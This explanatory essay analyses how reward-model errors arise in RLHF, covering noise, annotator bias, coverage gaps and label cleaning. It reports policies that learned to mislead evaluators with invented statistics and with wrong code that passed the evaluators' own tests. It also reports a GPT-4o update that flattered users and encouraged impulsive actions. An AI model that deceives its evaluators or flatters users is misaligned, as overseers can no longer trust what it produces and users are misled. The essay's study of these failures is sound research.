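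If comparable annotators contradict the reward model, a gap is likely, although a few chance errors in the training labels for rare answers can have the same effect. If they agree with it, the developer can't tell noise from bias. Experts alone can't distinguish bias from a gap, because they would contradict the model in both cases. It is therefore best to ask both groups about the same answers, since both normally contradict the model when there is a gap, but only the experts do when there is a bias.

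### Random errors on hard pairs

Some errors fit more than one column of the table. Suppose fabricated sources are hard to check, so 40% of labels flip on pairs that differ by one fabricated source, while only 5% flip on pairs that differ by one unit of accuracy. The flips are random within each pair, and most labels are still right, but the fitted weights are 1.68 for accuracy and −0.37 for fabricated sources, when they should be 2 and −3. An answer that is half a unit more accurate than its rival but has one more fabricated source then scores 0.47 higher, when it should score 2 lower.

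The tests would give conflicting results here. Comparable annotators who relabelled the pairs would often change the incorrect labels, which suggests label noise. Experts would find that every error on the pairs with a fabricated source favoured the dishonest answer, which suggests annotator bias. Adding a fabricated source to an answer would barely change its score, which suggests a coverage gap. A loss with a separate error rate for each kind of pair could restore the right weights, but only if the developer knew those rates.

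Differences in difficulty can also make errors look biased when annotators are unbiased. Suppose that annotators get 5% of 1,000 easy pairs wrong and 40% of 1,000 hard pairs, regardless of which answer is longer. The longer answer is better in half of the easy pairs and 80% of the hard ones, perhaps because hard questions need longer answers. Annotators then choose the shorter answer in 345 of their 450 errors. The developer has to compare error rates among pairs of similar difficulty to avoid mistaking this for a preference for shorter answers.

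Hard pairs and mislabelled pairs are difficult to tell apart in real data. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that sends hard pairs to people for labelling, and notes that errors in public datasets get mixed in with those pairs. Before testing the method on HH-RLHF, the researchers reversed the 25% of labels that a reward model trained on the full dataset had contradicted. This raised a DPO policy's win rate against its starting model from 51.0% to 55.7%. The gain suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong, but it doesn't show why the labels were wrong in the first place.

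### When a policy misleads its evaluators

Annotators may judge ordinary answers well but be misled by answers from an optimised policy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. For each passage question, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose one of two answers and argued for it. The study trained one version of this policy against a reward model for the task and another against a general reward model based on public chatbot comparisons. The programming policy earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward imitated how people checked programs in a pilot study.

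The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the passage answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
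| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so less effort doesn't explain the change. The passage policies had learned to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming policy wrote less readable code that often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. Policies trained on correct rewards misled people much less often.

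Before training, evaluators rejected most wrong answers about the passages, so voting would have reduced their errors. After training, they accepted most wrong answers. If evaluators erred independently at the rates for the task-specific reward model, a majority of three would accept 37% of wrong answers before training and 72% after. A developer who filled a coverage gap by having these evaluators label the policy's new answers would add a bias to the training data.

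A later replication casts doubt on how the policies came to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it against the text. This is an extreme coverage gap, because even perfect labels couldn't have taught the reward models to recognise a correct answer without the passage.

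Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas training in the original setup had left it at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the other changes also affected the result.

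The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward models lacked the passages because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain in the other two settings. Their results don't undermine the finding that some policies' answers can mislead people, but they weaken the evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such policies.

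Automatic labels can depend on the policy too. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) concerns reward models that score each step of a solution. To label a step, the developer has a policy continue from that step several times and counts how many attempts reach the right final answer. A wrong step can get a good label if the policy later corrects the mistake, and a correct step can get a bad label if the policy makes a mistake afterward. More attempts by the same policy reduce random error in the label, but not errors caused by that policy's strengths and weaknesses.

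### Bias from missing ratings

Data collection can bias ratings through what it leaves out, even when every recorded label is honest. Suppose a chatbot's users like 60% of the answers that agree with them and 60% of the answers that correct them. When they like an answer, they press thumbs-up 10% of the time if it agreed with them, but only 5% if it corrected them. When they dislike an answer of either kind, they press thumbs-down 5% of the time. The recorded ratings are then 75% positive for agreeing answers and 60% positive for correcting ones.

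The missing ratings are a gap in the data, but they give the reward model a bias toward agreement. Asking a random sample of all users to rate the same answers would reveal this bias, but asking the original raters again wouldn't.

### Checking labels with a committee of reward models

An annotation form can also leave out information by offering too few options. Yeh, Tao and colleagues found evidence of this in HH-RLHF (*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, 2024). They compared its labels with the preferences of eight leading public reward models. All eight agreed with the human label on 37% of pairs, four to seven agreed on another 37%, one to three on 19%, and none on 7%. They then took 40 pairs from each group and asked three new annotators to judge them and explain their choices. Unlike the original annotators, the new ones could answer "both are good"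 or "both are bad".

The explanations pointed to six sources of unreliability:

- plain mislabelling
- highly subjective questions
- different criteria for a good answer
- different thresholds for the same criteria
- harmful suggestions in both answers
- misinformation or irrelevant content in both answers

Plain mislabelling was the cause in 64% of the cases where the new annotators and all eight reward models rejected the original label. In 75% of the cases where the new annotators judged both answers bad, the problem was harmful, false or irrelevant content. The original form had forced annotators to pick one of these answers anyway, and they often did so on trivial grounds.

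None of the six sources is a taste that all annotators share, but the study was poorly suited to finding one. The new annotators relied on their own idea of a better answer, as the original ones had, so they were no better informed. Yeh and colleagues chose public reward models partly because these were less likely to have overfitted to errors in HH-RLHF, but their appendix lists HH-RLHF among the training data of five of the eight. Those five may have learned its annotators' tastes and even memorised some of their mistakes, so agreement among all eight is weak evidence that a label is right.

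Yeh and colleagues used the results to decide how to treat each kind of pair. They reversed the labels that no reward model supported, removed harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three supported, and kept the rest. GPT-4o judged a policy trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. The average score a separate reward model gave the policy's answers rose from 5.30 to 7.32. However, reversing every label that three or fewer reward models supported raised it to 7.40, so there is little evidence that treating the kinds of pairs differently added to the gain from cleaning.

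*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a follow-up, provides better evidence that the treatment matters. It compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Removing pairs when most of six reward models rejected the label gave the highest average score on every dataset, and reversing those labels did worse each time. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal raised the score from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversal lowered it to 3.2. When Yeh and Li inspected 50 of the rejected pairs from another dataset, many had vague prompts, and some labels were correct. Reversal helps only if the label is wrong, whereas removal also works when the prompt or both answers are bad.

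Yeh and Li had no gold labels, so they couldn't measure how many of the removed labels were wrong. If the committee has the same bias as the annotators, removing labels will also strengthen that bias, as the filters described earlier can.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified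 the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The published facts support bias more strongly than the other two failures. In a trial before release, a small group of users seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. This matches the table's entry for bias, in which comparable judges approve and better-informed ones object. But the evidence is thin, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style, testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and OpenAI gave no figures. It is also unclear whether users in general favoured agreement or only those who rated answers.

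Thumbs ratings must contain some random noise, since people misclick and change their minds. Noise alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent shift toward agreement, but OpenAI published no repeated ratings that would show how much noise there was.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before releasing the model. This gap in its evaluations helps explain why the company missed the problem, but not why training rewarded sycophancy. The reward signals may also have had a coverage gap if their training data contained few answers as sycophantic as the new model's. OpenAI's account doesn't describe that data.

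The way OpenAI combined its reward signals may have been a separate cause. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point for a sycophantic answer and user ratings add 0.5. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the answer loses 0.7 points overall. If the main signal has only 30%, the answer gains 0.05. Changing the weights is enough to make the combined reward favor sycophancy, even if neither signal has become less accurate.

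OpenAI could have separated these explanations by using each reward signal to score pairs of answers that differed only in sycophancy, asking experts to label the new model's answers, and retraining the model without the thumbs ratings. It reported no such results in either statement. Rolling back the whole update removed the problem without showing which change had caused it.
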